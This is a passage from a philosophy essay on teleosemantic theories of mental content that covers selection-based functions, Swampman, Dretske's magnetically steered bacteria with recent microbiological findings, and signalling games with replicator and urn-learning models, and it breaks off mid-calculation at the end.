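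Newman's objection applies to dances and places too, so the mere existence of a rule matching them means little. History determines which rule is the right one, and Millikan's is the rule that explains how the followers' ancestors found nectar. Suppose a mutation made every dancer in a hive swap left and right, while the followers kept flying by the old rule. The dances would carry as many bits about the nectar as before, like the weathervane mounted backwards, but they would be false unless the nectar lay directly towards or away from the sun.

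### Starting from desires, or from causes

Papineau also explains content by use, but he starts with desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. The content of a belief is, roughly, the condition that guarantees acting on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If a belief leads someone who wants food to go to the fridge, its content is that there is food in the fridge, since that would make the trip succeed. The trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is, so Papineau compares different sets of beliefs to work out what each belief contributes.

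Some desires have no suitable history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Other people want sunny weather, which wanting can't bring about. Papineau could reply that basic desires and beliefs give content to the concepts in them, and that people recombine these concepts into new desires. According to the Encyclopedia, this reply needs more detail to be convincing.

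Papineau's later account also makes the relevant ends narrower than survival. Each part of a body has its own job. The heart's job is to pump, and it has done that job even if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. The job of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and it has done that job even if the stomach then fails. The states that guide a thirsty animal are therefore about water, not whatever would help it to survive and breed.

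Neander returned to the system that produces the state. On her theory, which covers only sensory states, a state represents the cause that the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. If selection favoured a visual system partly because red things put it into a certain state, then that state means that something red is there. The state is false when a colour illusion causes it. But the light that reaches the eye also causes the state, so Neander adds that the system must respond to the light as a means of responding to the red thing.

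On Neander's theory, a sense can represent only what it can respond to. Eyes don't respond to nutritional value, so she holds that a frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan holds that it represents food. Neander's answer fits mainstream research on vision, which holds that the brain represents the surface features of objects before anything deeper. But her theory can't cover thought in general because, as Millikan observed, we can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow never causes those thoughts.

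### The kimu and the snorf

The two approaches also disagree about an imaginary animal that Paul Pietroski described in 1992. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red things. These kimu enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Climbing keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads solely for that reason.

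Pietroski thinks that B means "red". On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf, because the absence of snorf, not the colour, explains why acting on B helped the kimu's ancestors. Yet today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. As a test, Pietroski suggests planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf, which the kimu will eagerly join.

Millikan accepts that B is about snorf. She argues that a state can be about something other than the property that triggers it, because otherwise a tortoise could never think of its food as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Price, another defender of this view, adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. Both theories predict that the kimu will run to the flag, so the flag doesn't settle the matter. The theories differ about whether the kimu have misrepresented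 anything: Millikan's makes B false because the place is full of snorf, while Neander's makes B true because the flag is red, even though the kimu die.

Critics also argue that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A frog that catches an infected fly gets ill, and a frog that snaps at a fly next to a crow may get eaten, so the theory seems to imply that the frog's state means "food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby". Similarly, a bee's dance leads to success only if no spider is waiting in the flowers, but the dance doesn't seem to represent anything about spiders.

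Millikan replies that a signal can have such a content only if its producer has the function of making signals that match that content. To do this, the producer would have to respond to something that carries information about spiders. This gives the producer a larger role than readers found in her early account, where the consumer seemed to determine the content alone, and brings her closer to Neander. She can still say that B is about snorf, but only because red things at dawn on the kimu's hills do carry the information that no snorf are around.

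### A man without a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But none of his parts has a history of selection, so on selected-effect theories his heart has no function and his brain states represent nothing. Millikan described a similar double and drew the same conclusion, adding that when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function.

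Many people find it absurd to say that Swampman has no beliefs. Millikan compares his heart to fool's gold. Complexity and goal-directed behaviour are reliable signs of function, as red litmus paper is a reliable sign of acid, but turning litmus red isn't what makes something an acid. Nothing nearly as complex as Swampman has ever come about without selection, so people have had no reason to distinguish these signs from function itself. Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs, since he takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who admits that beliefs without functions are possible can no longer hope to reduce beliefs to functions.

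The intuition that Swampman's states have content is harder to resist for conscious experience. If he has a sensation of red, it seems to him that something is red, and that sounds like a state with content. Defenders of the selection account have to deny either that his present physical state is enough for consciousness or that conscious experience always has content.

Swampman's brain obeys the same equations as Davidson's, and he regulates his temperature just as well. Any theorem about prediction or regulation that concerns only a system's present dynamics therefore applies to Swampman if it applies to Davidson. If content depends on a history of selection, no such theorem can show that a system represents anything.

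### What counts as selection?

Evolution is slow, and people learn to represent things their ancestors never met. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports the objection that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new traits, such as behaviours learned through reward. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, therefore drops the requirement that things with functions reproduce. On his account, a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer reproduce more, or last longer, than others in its population.

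His main example is the brain. A developing brain forms many connections between nerve cells and later loses a large share of them. Frequently active connections tend to survive, and the activity of some can trigger the loss of others. The survivors remain because of what they did, even though connections don't have offspring. An infant may likewise learn by trial and error that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and keep using the piercing cry. Training a neural network may be another example, since it keeps the adjustments that reduce error.

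Brandon Conley thinks the older theory can already account for the brain. Evolution produced the mechanism that prunes connections, so the surviving connections can derive their functions from that mechanism, as the octopus's pattern derives its function from the mechanism in its skin.

If persistence counts as selection, a selection-based account may assign functions to far too many things. Waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones, yet nobody thinks that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Earth scientists sometimes speak of selection among landforms, but a geography page at the University of Kentucky reduces the principle to "persistent forms persist", which is nearly a tautology.

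Garson first answered that the rocks aren't a population, since one rock wearing down doesn't affect the others. Neander countered with the example of a pile of rocks that grind against one another. Garson replied that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. Schulte then suggested a rockfall, and Conley a rock tumbler, in which any rock can hit any other. In a later paper, Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another by using a common resource. Two mice racing for the same pellet meet this condition, because if one eats it, the other can't. Rocks that smash into each other don't meet it, because they don't use a common resource.

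Requiring reproduction again wouldn't avoid the problem, as Garson points out. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, but a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning. Another philosopher imagined a machine with gaps that smoother ball bearings are more likely to fall into. The machine duplicates the bearings that fall in, so smooth ones take over. Few people would say that this gives smoothness a function.

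Bourrat thinks the search for a dividing line is a mistake. In his view, the hardness of the rocks has the function of resisting erosion, but only in a weak and uninteresting way. Things that only persist can't build up anything like an eye, because they have no offspring in which a useful change could spread and pick up further changes. He suggests measuring how much selection has contributed to a trait and treating functions as a matter of degree. He accepts that representation might then come in degrees too.

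### A rock, a convection cell and a lineage of cells

One can sort the states of Thobani's rock into groups that match the waves. The rock isn't a representation under any of these theories, because selection never favoured it for that match. Even if Bourrat is right about hardness, the rock's function would be to resist erosion, not to indicate anything. Having a function also isn't enough for content, since a heart has a function and represents nothing.

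In a convection cell, fluid heated from below rises in the middle, cools, sinks at the edges and warms up again, and the circulation keeps itself going while the heat lasts. The cell seems to pass Wright's simple test, since the rising flow is there partly because it draws in more warm fluid from below. But it fails Neander's and Millikan's tests, because it isn't a copy of earlier cells that did well.

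Garson's definition of function may not exclude convection cells, though they seem to belong with the hurricanes and candle flames that he lists as having no functions. The cells in a single pan draw on the same heat and fluid. If a vigorous cell grows by taking in fluid from a weaker neighbour, it outlasts the neighbour by using something both need. Vigorous circulation would then have a function. Garson could reply that a convection cell doesn't use heat as a resource in the relevant sense, but he would have to say what that sense is. Even if the circulation had a function, it wouldn't represent anything, since no part of the cell produces a signal for another part to act on.

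Suppose each cell in a lineage of single-celled organisms has a receptor that changes shape when it binds a certain sugar, and the change prompts the cell to make an enzyme that digests the sugar. In the past, cells with the receptor outgrew cells without it. The receptor is the producer, and the machinery that makes the enzyme is the consumer. The changed shape means that the sugar is present, because the enzyme helped only when there was sugar to digest. If the sugar is absent and a chemist adds a molecule that fits the receptor but that the enzyme can't digest, the cell makes the enzyme for nothing and the state is false.

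Some philosophers find this too generous. Tyler Burge argues that we should attribute representations to a system only if they help explain its psychology, and that they don't for bacteria and plants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Schulte's stricter version requires a sensory system that can track a constant size, colour or shape while the incoming signal varies, which the sugar receptor would not meet.

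The lineage also poses a problem for Garson's condition about resources. Suppose two strains grow in a flask with more food than they can use, and the strain with the receptor divides faster. The biologist Richard Lewontin counted such a case as natural selection. But neither strain affects the other's access to food, so on Garson's definition the receptor's success gives it no function until the food runs short.

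| Trait | Functions require copying (Neander, Millikan) | Functions require a shared resource (Garson) | Any sorting gives a function (Bourrat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness of rocks on a beach | None | None | Weak |
| Vigour of convection cells in one pan | None | Apparently yes | Weak |
| Sugar receptor, food scarce | Yes | Yes | Stronger |
| Sugar receptor, food plentiful | Yes | None | Stronger |

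### Functions without a history

The organisational account bases functions on present self-maintenance instead of past selection. A part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart supplies the body with blood, and the body feeds and repairs the heart. Swampman's heart therefore has a function from its first beat. A rock has no parts that maintain one another, so its hardness has no function. A useful mutation has a function in the first cell that carries it, whereas on selected-effect theories it has none until selection has favoured it.

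The convection cell is a problem for this account too. The rising fluid maintains the circulation, and the circulation supplies more fluid to rise, so the flow has a function under the simplest version of the account. Excluding the convection cell requires a further condition, for example that the system have several distinct parts that do different work and depend on one another.

Some related theories also look to the present. Dussault and Bouchard, in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, consider what a species' role in an ecosystem consists of. They find that Garson's theory avoids some of the problems that made the older theory a poor fit for ecology, but they still prefer to define functions as present propensities to enhance persistence. Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. He then moves from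 function to content in much the same way as Dretske. On his account, a sensory state means that something is so if whatever produces the state has the function of making it carry that information, and if the state can guide the agent's behaviour accordingly.

Malfunction is harder to explain without history. A stopped heart no longer helps to maintain anything, so it seems to have lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Millikan raises this objection against non-historical theories in general. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, since pumping would help. But clearing the blood of toxins would also help, and that isn't a function of the heart.

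Piccinini can appeal to the population instead, and say that a stopped heart is malfunctioning because hearts regularly keep people alive. That works for Davidson, but Swampman doesn't belong to any population by descent. If other people's hearts set the standard for his, we need a reason why resemblance to them should count when ancestry doesn't. If nothing sets a standard for his heart, it isn't malfunctioning even when it stops, and his brain states can't be false.

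## What does a bacterium steered by magnetism represent?

Even when natural selection has clearly shaped a mechanism, that history may not settle what the mechanism's states represent. The standard example comes from Dretske (1986). Some marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. In the Northern Hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes down into the ground, so a cell that follows the field towards magnetic north also swims down, towards mud that contains little oxygen. Dretske wanted to find "nature's way of making a mistake", independent of human purposes. As Feser (2010) explains, he looked for it where a natural function comes from a biological need. A bar magnet held near the cells can lead them up towards the surface, where the oxygen kills them.

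Whether the doomed cell has made a mistake depends on what its heading represents. The heading is false if it means that oxygen-poor water lies that way, but true if it means only that the magnetic field at that spot runs that way. The heading could also represent the direction of the Earth's own field. It would then be false beside the magnet but true for a northern cell released in the sea off Australia, where the field slopes up out of the ground and following it north leads to the surface.

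| What the heading means | Northern sea floor | Beside the bar magnet | Moved to the Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-poor water is that way | True | False | False |
| The Earth's field runs that way | True | False | True |
| The field here runs that way | True | True | True |

The selection history fits every row of the table. The ancestors of these cells survived because they headed for water with little oxygen, which they did by lining up with the magnetic field. Selection therefore favoured both lining up with the field and heading away from oxygen, so we can describe the function of the magnets either way. Dretske concluded that his theory, as it stood, couldn't count the case as a clear error.

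### What microbiologists have found

The magnets work like a compass needle fixed inside the cell, so the whole cell turns with them. Physics Today reported in 1979 that, according to a calculation based on this idea, a cell would take 0.4 seconds to turn round when the Earth's field reversed. The observed time was about one second, close enough to support the idea. The report also explained that a bacterium might need a compass to find the bottom because it is too small to feel any difference in pressure between its upper and lower sides. Kirschvink's *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* likewise describes a passive, three-dimensional compass. Passive turning needs no help from the cell, so it should work on a dead one too.

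The magnets give the cell a line along the field to swim on, which reduces its search from three dimensions to one. They don't determine which way it swims along that line. According to *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, that depends on which way its flagella rotate, and chemical conditions such as the oxygen level mainly control the rotation.

Magnetically steered bacteria can detect oxygen, or something closely tied to it, without their magnets. In *A Two‐Protein Chemoreceptor Complex Regulates Oxygen Thresholds in Bacterial Magneto‐Aerotaxis*, Herz, Weigel and colleagues (2025) studied *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*, which has 55 genes for chemoreceptors, the proteins with which bacteria detect chemicals. They deleted eleven receptors one at a time, and no deletion significantly impaired the cells' alignment with a magnetic field. They then cancelled the magnetic field and observed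 where cells gathered in a thin glass tube. Normal cells gathered about 3 millimetres from the air, but cells lacking one particular receptor gathered about 1.8 millimetres from it, where there is more oxygen. That receptor must therefore drive cells away from oxygen without help from the magnets.

Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, grew the same species for about ten generations under a field that pointed either down, as in the north, or up, as in the south. They then tested how well the cells gathered in the layer of water with the oxygen level that suited them. Under a northern field, cells raised under a southern field formed a band with a peak 75 per cent weaker than that of cells raised under a northern field. A mutant strain without magnets formed much the same band whichever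 way the field pointed. It did about as well as the magnetic cells that matched the field, and clearly better than those that didn't. The magnets may help more in real sediment than they did in a glass tube.

*M. gryphiswaldense* has more than one way of detecting oxygen-poor water, though philosophers usually describe Dretske's bacterium as having only one. Their description might still fit Dretske's cells, which live in the sea and can't tolerate oxygen, whereas *M. gryphiswaldense* belongs to a freshwater genus and likes a little. One could also simply stipulate a creature with only a magnet. But the puzzle remains even if there are several routes. Dretske pointed out that if the cells also detected dim light, their history would fit the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light" as well as it fits the function of indicating oxygen-poor water. An oxygen receptor isn't in direct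 contact with the distant mud either. The one that Herz and colleagues studied works through a molecule inside the cell that gains and loses electrons, and it seems to play a part in sensing nitrate as well as oxygen. So one can also ask whether this receptor's state is about oxygen or about something nearer.

The biology does change what the bar magnet shows. In the 1990s Frankel and colleagues distinguished two ways in which bacteria combine magnets with oxygen sensing, as *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* explains. *Axial* cells compare the oxygen level from moment to moment and turn back when it changes for the worse. Reversing the field doesn't affect where they stay. *Polar* cells keep swimming one way along the field for as long as the oxygen is above a certain threshold. Dretske's magnet should therefore mislead only polar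 cells, and their sense of oxygen would make things worse. A polar cell near the surface meets too much oxygen, which is exactly the condition in which it keeps going the same way along the field, and the magnet has made that way up. (The distinction may be less sharp than this, since Weigel and Pfeiffer mention evidence that axial behaviour in this genus is partly a product of laboratory culture.)

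There is good evidence that selection favoured the link between the field and oxygen. Weigel and Pfeiffer report that most magnetic bacteria in the north swim north when oxygen is present, most in the south swim south, and the two kinds are about equally common near the magnetic equator, where the field is level. When researchers kept sediment under a reversed field, the population's preferred direction reversed within weeks.

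*South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* (Simmons et al., 2006) reports an exception from Salt Pond, a marine basin in Massachusetts. Over 90 per cent of the cells of one barbell-shaped bacterium swam south when exposed to air. In the pond this should have carried them up towards the oxygen, yet they lived just below the oxygen layer, alongside bacteria that swam north. Simmons warns that cells may behave differently in the pond, where they rarely if ever meet as much oxygen as in a drop of water under a microscope. Nobody yet knows what advantage the barbell's direction of swimming gave its ancestors, so we can't yet work out what its heading means from a theory that bases content on past advantages.

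### The distality problem and the frog

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several difficulties that philosophers have used the bacterium to illustrate. Dretske seems to have worried mainly about the *distality problem*, the difficulty of explaining why a state is about a distant cause and not the nearer signal that carries information about it. When we see a chair across the room, the light it reflects causes a pattern of activity in the retina, which leads to a state in the brain. Any selection for responding to chairs was also selection for responding to that light, yet we see the chair and not the light.

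The bacterium differs from the chair in a way that matters for some of the proposed solutions. The light comes from the chair, but the magnetic field doesn't come from the oxygen-poor mud. The field is a reliable sign of where oxygen is low because it happens to slope down in the Northern Hemisphere and oxygen enters the water from above.

Another difficulty is how specific the content is. The frog's visual state helped its ancestors because it occurred in response to small, dark, moving things, so the frogs could catch them, eat, and survive to breed. Selection favoured the mechanism for all of this. Neander made the same point with a herd of antelope whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen. The animals can then climb to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so they are better nourished and resist disease. Every step helped to spread the trait, and it isn't obvious which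 is its function. With the frog, we have to choose whether the state represents the look of the prey or its food value, even if some small, dark, moving things aren't food.

Fodor raised a further difficulty about properties that always occur together. He supposed, unrealistically, that the flies in the frog's pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Then every snap that helped an ancestor was a snap at both, and no past event favours one description over the other. The choice still determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a thrown lead pellet has made a mistake if its state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor argued that if the content depends on how we choose to describe the function, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

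### Learning new signs

Dretske answered the distality problem by requiring learning. Suppose an animal can learn to recognise food by sight, then by smell, then by the sound of someone opening a tin, and could keep learning new signs without limit. The signs that trigger the internal state by which it recognises food would keep changing, but they would all be signs of food. The state therefore can't have the function of indicating any fixed list of signs, so its function must be to indicate food.

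But at any moment the animal has learned only a limited number of signs. A critic can say that the state has the function of indicating one or another of these signs, and that its function changes each time the animal learns a new one. Garson and Schulte have recently debated whether learning solves the problem. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, argue that Dretske's analysis counts simple conditioning as involving representation but misses features that human representation must have.

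A single bacterium can't learn new signs for the same condition, as Dretske requires, but a lineage of bacteria does something a little like learning. After about ten generations under a reversed field, most descendants of *M. gryphiswaldense* swim the opposite way along the field and reach the same oxygen level as their ancestors. Because the sign has changed while its use has stayed the same, Dretske's reasoning gives some support for thinking that the heading is about oxygen. That support is limited because the lineage has only two signs to switch between, one for each direction along the field, and Dretske needed an open-ended list.

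### What the consumer needs

On Millikan's theory, the state that makes a frog snap at a fly means food, not the light from the fly or the image on the retina, because neither of those nourished frogs. The state also means food rather than something dark or a fly, even when those properties always occur together, because being dark or being a fly doesn't explain why swallowing the object kept the frog alive.

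DeLancey's lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, apply Millikan's theory to the bacterium. Oxygen doesn't turn the magnets, but selection favoured them because they moved the cell away from oxygen. On this theory, their content is therefore something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen", and the cell that follows the bar magnet has a false representation.

Millikan's theory requires a producer that sends a signal to a consumer, and such a signal is hard to find in the bacterium. The magnets turn the cell and the flagella push it along, but the flagella respond to the chemoreceptors, not to the magnets. Weigel and Pfeiffer's tentative model of why a cell prefers one direction includes no mechanism for sensing the field. Millikan could say that the cell's heading is itself the signal, and that the flagella use it when they push.

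That reply would count many things as representations. Suppose selection has given a plant's seeds a tuft that turns them point-down as they fall, so that the root starts out facing the soil. The tuft would be the producer, the root would be the consumer, and the seed's angle would mean that the ground is in the direction the seed points. If a gust laid the seed on its side, its angle would be false. Perhaps a defender of the theory can accept this, but few people would have thought that a seed's angle could be true or false.

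### What the sensor responds to

For Neander, the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving, because that is what its eyes respond to. They don't respond to whether an insect is a true fly, so the state is not about flies even if flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a lead pellet is therefore not mistaken. But a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, which she counts as an error.

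Neander excludes the near signal by counting the response to light as only a means of responding to the object. Price and Artiga doubt that this fits the rest of her theory. Ganson objects instead to Neander's requirement that the thing represented be a cause of the state. We judge distance partly from cues that are correlated with distance but aren't effects of it, so Neander's theory has trouble allowing that we see how far away things are.

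Oxygen-poor mud has no effect on the magnets, so by Neander's test the cell's heading can't be about oxygen, even though it helps the cell find the right level. It could at most be about the Earth's field, if the cell responds to the field at its own location as a means of responding to the Earth's. The bar magnet would then cause a fatal error, but the error would be about the Earth's field. A northern cell that swam up to its death off Australia would have made no error, because it would have followed the Earth's field correctly. Neander could accept all this, or she could say that her theory covers only sensory systems and that magnets that turn the cell like a compass needle don't count as one.

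### Constancy and kinds

Schulte defends Neander's theory as consistent but thinks it gives the wrong contents in some hypothetical cases and arguably in some real ones, such as smell, and he has developed a modified version. His requirement that a sense track something constant through a varying signal also bears on whether a perceptual state represents a distant object or the signal that reaches the senses. Someone who walks round a table receives a different pattern of light at every step but goes on seeing a rectangle. The perceptual state stays the same when the light changes, which is a good reason to say that it is about the table.

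The bacterium has no such constancy. Its magnets turn with whatever field is present, and nothing in the cell corrects for a bar magnet, so under this condition its heading represents nothing. A drawback of the condition is that it denies content to any sense without such corrections, however well that sense guides an animal. Constancy also doesn't settle how specific the content is. A frog might see an object as the same size at every distance, and we would still have to ask whether its state represents a small thing or a meal.

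Agar avoids the choice by including all the properties, so that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food". Martínez takes the state to be about the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. In the pond, they occur together because flies have all of them, so on his view the state means roughly "fly". Artiga combines this proposal with Millikan's theory and extends it to representations that aren't about natural kinds.

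He needs the extension because the flies, moths and beetles a frog eats don't form a single kind of insect, and a broader kind, such as insects in general, would include many that are too big to swallow. In the bacterium's case, magnetic north is linked with low oxygen by the slope of the Earth's field and the fact that oxygen enters water from the top, not by any kind of thing. It would be strange to say that the cell's heading is about that combination.

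### Leaving the content open

Some philosophers think there is nothing to solve. Dennett regards the indeterminacy in these cases as harmless. Papineau once held that creatures without beliefs and desires have no determinate contents, though he later changed his mind. In 2021 Bergman argued that the frog's state is indeterminate, but more like a vague word than a word that could mean anything. He thinks philosophers keep disagreeing about the frog because no answer is the right one.

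The heading of Dretske's cell can be false even if it has no definite content. This matters because a state that can't be false isn't a representation. In that case there may be no fact about whether the bar magnet makes the heading false, but other errors are clear. Weigel and Pfeiffer note that bacteria of this genus line up only moderately well with fields as weak as the Earth's. If a cell ends up pointing sideways, neither along the field nor towards low oxygen, its heading is false on every row of the table. Similarly, when the brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg, it is in error whether its state represents flies or frog food, because the leg is neither.

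Bergman also sees good reasons to think that human beliefs aren't indeterminate in this way. A frog responds the same way to flies, food and small dark specks, so its behavior doesn't distinguish them. But a person can want a fly for a collection or want it off a sandwich, and can notice that a speck on the window isn't a fly.

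## How do signals come to mean something between a sender and a receiver?

Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer, and it is hard to find a signal that passes between them inside a bacterium. A signalling game includes both by definition, as a sender and a receiver. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could get their meanings by convention. *Communication and Representation* (2020) treats his game as a "minimal model" of communication in general, including signalling within a single organism.

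One player, the sender, sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. The other player, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it.

Suppose one monkey keeps lookout while another looks for food. The danger is equally likely to be an eagle or a leopard. The lookout can bark or cough. The forager can hide in the bushes, which is right for an eagle, or climb a tree, which is right for a leopard. If the forager does the right thing, each monkey scores 1, and otherwise each scores 0. The table gives their average score for every pair of rules, one for which call the lookout makes and one for how the forager responds.

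| Lookout's rule | Bark: hide; cough: climb | Bark: climb; cough: hide | Always hide | Always climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark for eagles, cough for leopards | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Cough for eagles, bark for leopards | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always bark | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always cough | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two pairs of rules that score 1 are the *signalling systems*. Each is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that a player who changes its rule while the other keeps to theirs does worse. There are also four equilibria in which the lookout always makes the same call and the forager always does the same thing. Neither player gains by changing alone, because the forager can't use a call that never varies, and the lookout can't influence a forager who ignores the calls. It is also an equilibrium if the lookout picks calls at random regardless of the predator and the forager picks acts at random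 regardless of the call. The calls carry no information in either the constant or the random equilibria.

### Starting without a language

People need a language to agree on a code, so W. V. Quine and others doubted that convention could explain meaning. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger 2007) describes David Lewis's answer, which is that a convention can arise without an agreement if one option stands out. For example, someone who finds quicksand could warn others by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Once a sender and receiver use a signalling system, they keep to it because each knows that the other is rational and knows the signalling game, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

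The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked where this shared knowledge comes from, and what happens when no option stands out, as with the bark and the cough. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only for people who already see it as standing for a person. To answer these questions, Skyrms replaced the reasoning with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, an approach he developed in *Signals* (2010).

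The *replicator dynamics* is a standard model of selection in which a rule spreads if it scores above the population's average and declines if it scores below. If 51 per cent of lookouts bark for eagles and cough for leopards, and the rest do the reverse, a forager who hides at a bark and climbs at a cough scores 0.51 on average, one who does the reverse scores 0.49, and one who ignores the calls scores 0.50. The first kind of forager spreads, which gives an advantage to the lookouts who bark for eagles, and their spread in turn favours the foragers who understand them. A small accidental majority grows into a shared code, and the opposite majority would have led to the other code. For two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to one of the two signalling systems.

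If eagles instead make up 90 per cent of the danger, a forager who always hides scores 0.9, while one who follows the majority code still scores 0.51. Foragers who ignore the calls take over, and once nobody is listening, selection no longer favours one lookout's rule over another's. In *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008), the population can stay in this state as long as each code's share among lookouts is between 10 and 90 per cent. A whole region of starting points leads to it.

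Whether the monkeys develop a code also depends on how important it is to communicate each state, so Hofbauer and Huttegger weight each state by its probability and its importance. If eagles were nine times as likely as leopards, but communicating correctly about leopards mattered nine times as much, the two states would have equal weight and the monkeys would almost always develop a code.

Mutation can also rescue communication. Random changes among foragers keep a few of them listening, which gives selection something to work on among lookouts. Random changes among lookouts push the two codes back towards equal shares, which makes the calls useless. Hofbauer and Huttegger showed that, when mutations are rare, the population reaches a signalling system from almost every starting point if

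(receivers' mutation rate) / (senders' mutation rate) ≥ (2p − 1)²,

where p is the weight of the weightier state. With p = 0.9, the receivers' rate must be at least 64 per cent of the senders' rate, so equal rates are enough. If the receivers' rate is lower, the population can get stuck with calls that carry almost no information.

With three states, a full code isn't guaranteed even when the states are equally likely. Suppose snakes are a third danger that requires its own response, and the lookout has a third call, a whistle. The lookout barks or whistles for eagles and coughs for both leopards and snakes. The forager hides at a bark or a whistle, and at a cough sometimes climbs and sometimes does what is right for a snake. The forager responds correctly two times in three. The lookout can't do better by whistling for snakes, because the forager would hide, and the forager can't do better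 by responding differently to whistles, because they currently mean eagles. A significant share of starting points leads to partial communication of this kind. The success rate can be lower with more states. With ten, a population can get stuck in an equilibrium where the receiver does the right thing only two times in ten.

Chance can undo partial communication, though. If lookouts who both whistle and bark for eagles happen to stop whistling, they lose nothing, and the whistle becomes available to signal snakes. Huttegger found that only perfect communication withstands both selection and this kind of drift.

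### Learning with balls in urns

Two individuals can also learn a code by repeating what worked. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues modelled each player's memory as a set of urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. In the monkeys' case, the lookout's eagle urn and leopard urn each start with one "bark" ball and one "cough" ball, and the forager's bark urn and cough urn each start with one "hide" ball and one "climb" ball. When an eagle appears, the lookout draws a ball from its eagle urn and makes that call. The forager draws a ball from the urn for that call and performs that act. Both put their balls back, and each adds another ball of the kind it drew only if the act was right.

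Suppose that in the first round there is an eagle, the lookout barks, and the forager hides. The eagle urn now has two bark balls and one cough ball, and the bark urn has two hide balls and one climb ball. The next time an eagle comes, the chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or 61 per cent. For a leopard the chance falls to (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2), or 42 per cent. The average has risen only from 50 to 51 per cent. But when the monkeys succeed with a leopard, the chance that the lookout coughed is now 60 per cent. So a success that paired barks with eagles makes it more likely that coughs will become paired with leopards.

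Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1. Each code wins half the time. The main threat was that the players might settle into meaningless calling. To rule it out, the proof follows the quantity

Q = (bark, eagle) × (cough, leopard) − (cough, eagle) × (bark, leopard),

where each term is the share of the lookout's balls of that kind. If Q is zero, the two urns have the same mix of calls, so a call reveals nothing about the predator. Argiento and colleagues showed that learning on average pushes Q further from zero whenever it isn't zero already, and that the randomness of the draws keeps the players from balancing exactly at zero.

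The theorem concerns the long run, and this kind of learning can be very slow. In simulations where the states had unequal probabilities, the receiver sometimes ended up ignoring the signals and always choosing the act that suited the more likely state. With three states, three signals and three acts, the players sometimes reached a full code and sometimes seemed to settle into partial communication. Because convergence is slow, Argiento and colleagues weren't sure that the pairs with partial communication had settled.

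Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès answered much of this question in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011). They proved that, for any number of states and signals, the expected payoff rises on average and converges. They also showed which codes can survive. Two signals may stand for one state, as synonyms, and one signal may stand for several states, as a bottleneck, but no link between a state and a signal can belong to both a synonym and a bottleneck. Any code that meets this condition is a possible outcome. The monkeys' partial code meets it, since the bark and the whistle are synonyms only for eagles and the cough is a bottleneck only for leopards and snakes. These learners can therefore settle permanently on a partial code. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) builds on the same two-state game and the same kind of urn learning.

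### What a call says, in bits

These models explain how a population comes to coordinate, but not what a call means. Skyrms uses the same measure as Scarantino, log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]. He calculates it for every state and takes the resulting list of numbers, or vector, to be the signal's content.

Suppose that the two predators are equally likely, and that the lookout barks for every eagle and for 10 per cent of leopards. It barks on (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 55 per cent of occasions, so the chance of an eagle given a bark is 0.5/0.55, or 91 per cent, and the chance of a leopard is 9 per cent. The content of the bark is therefore

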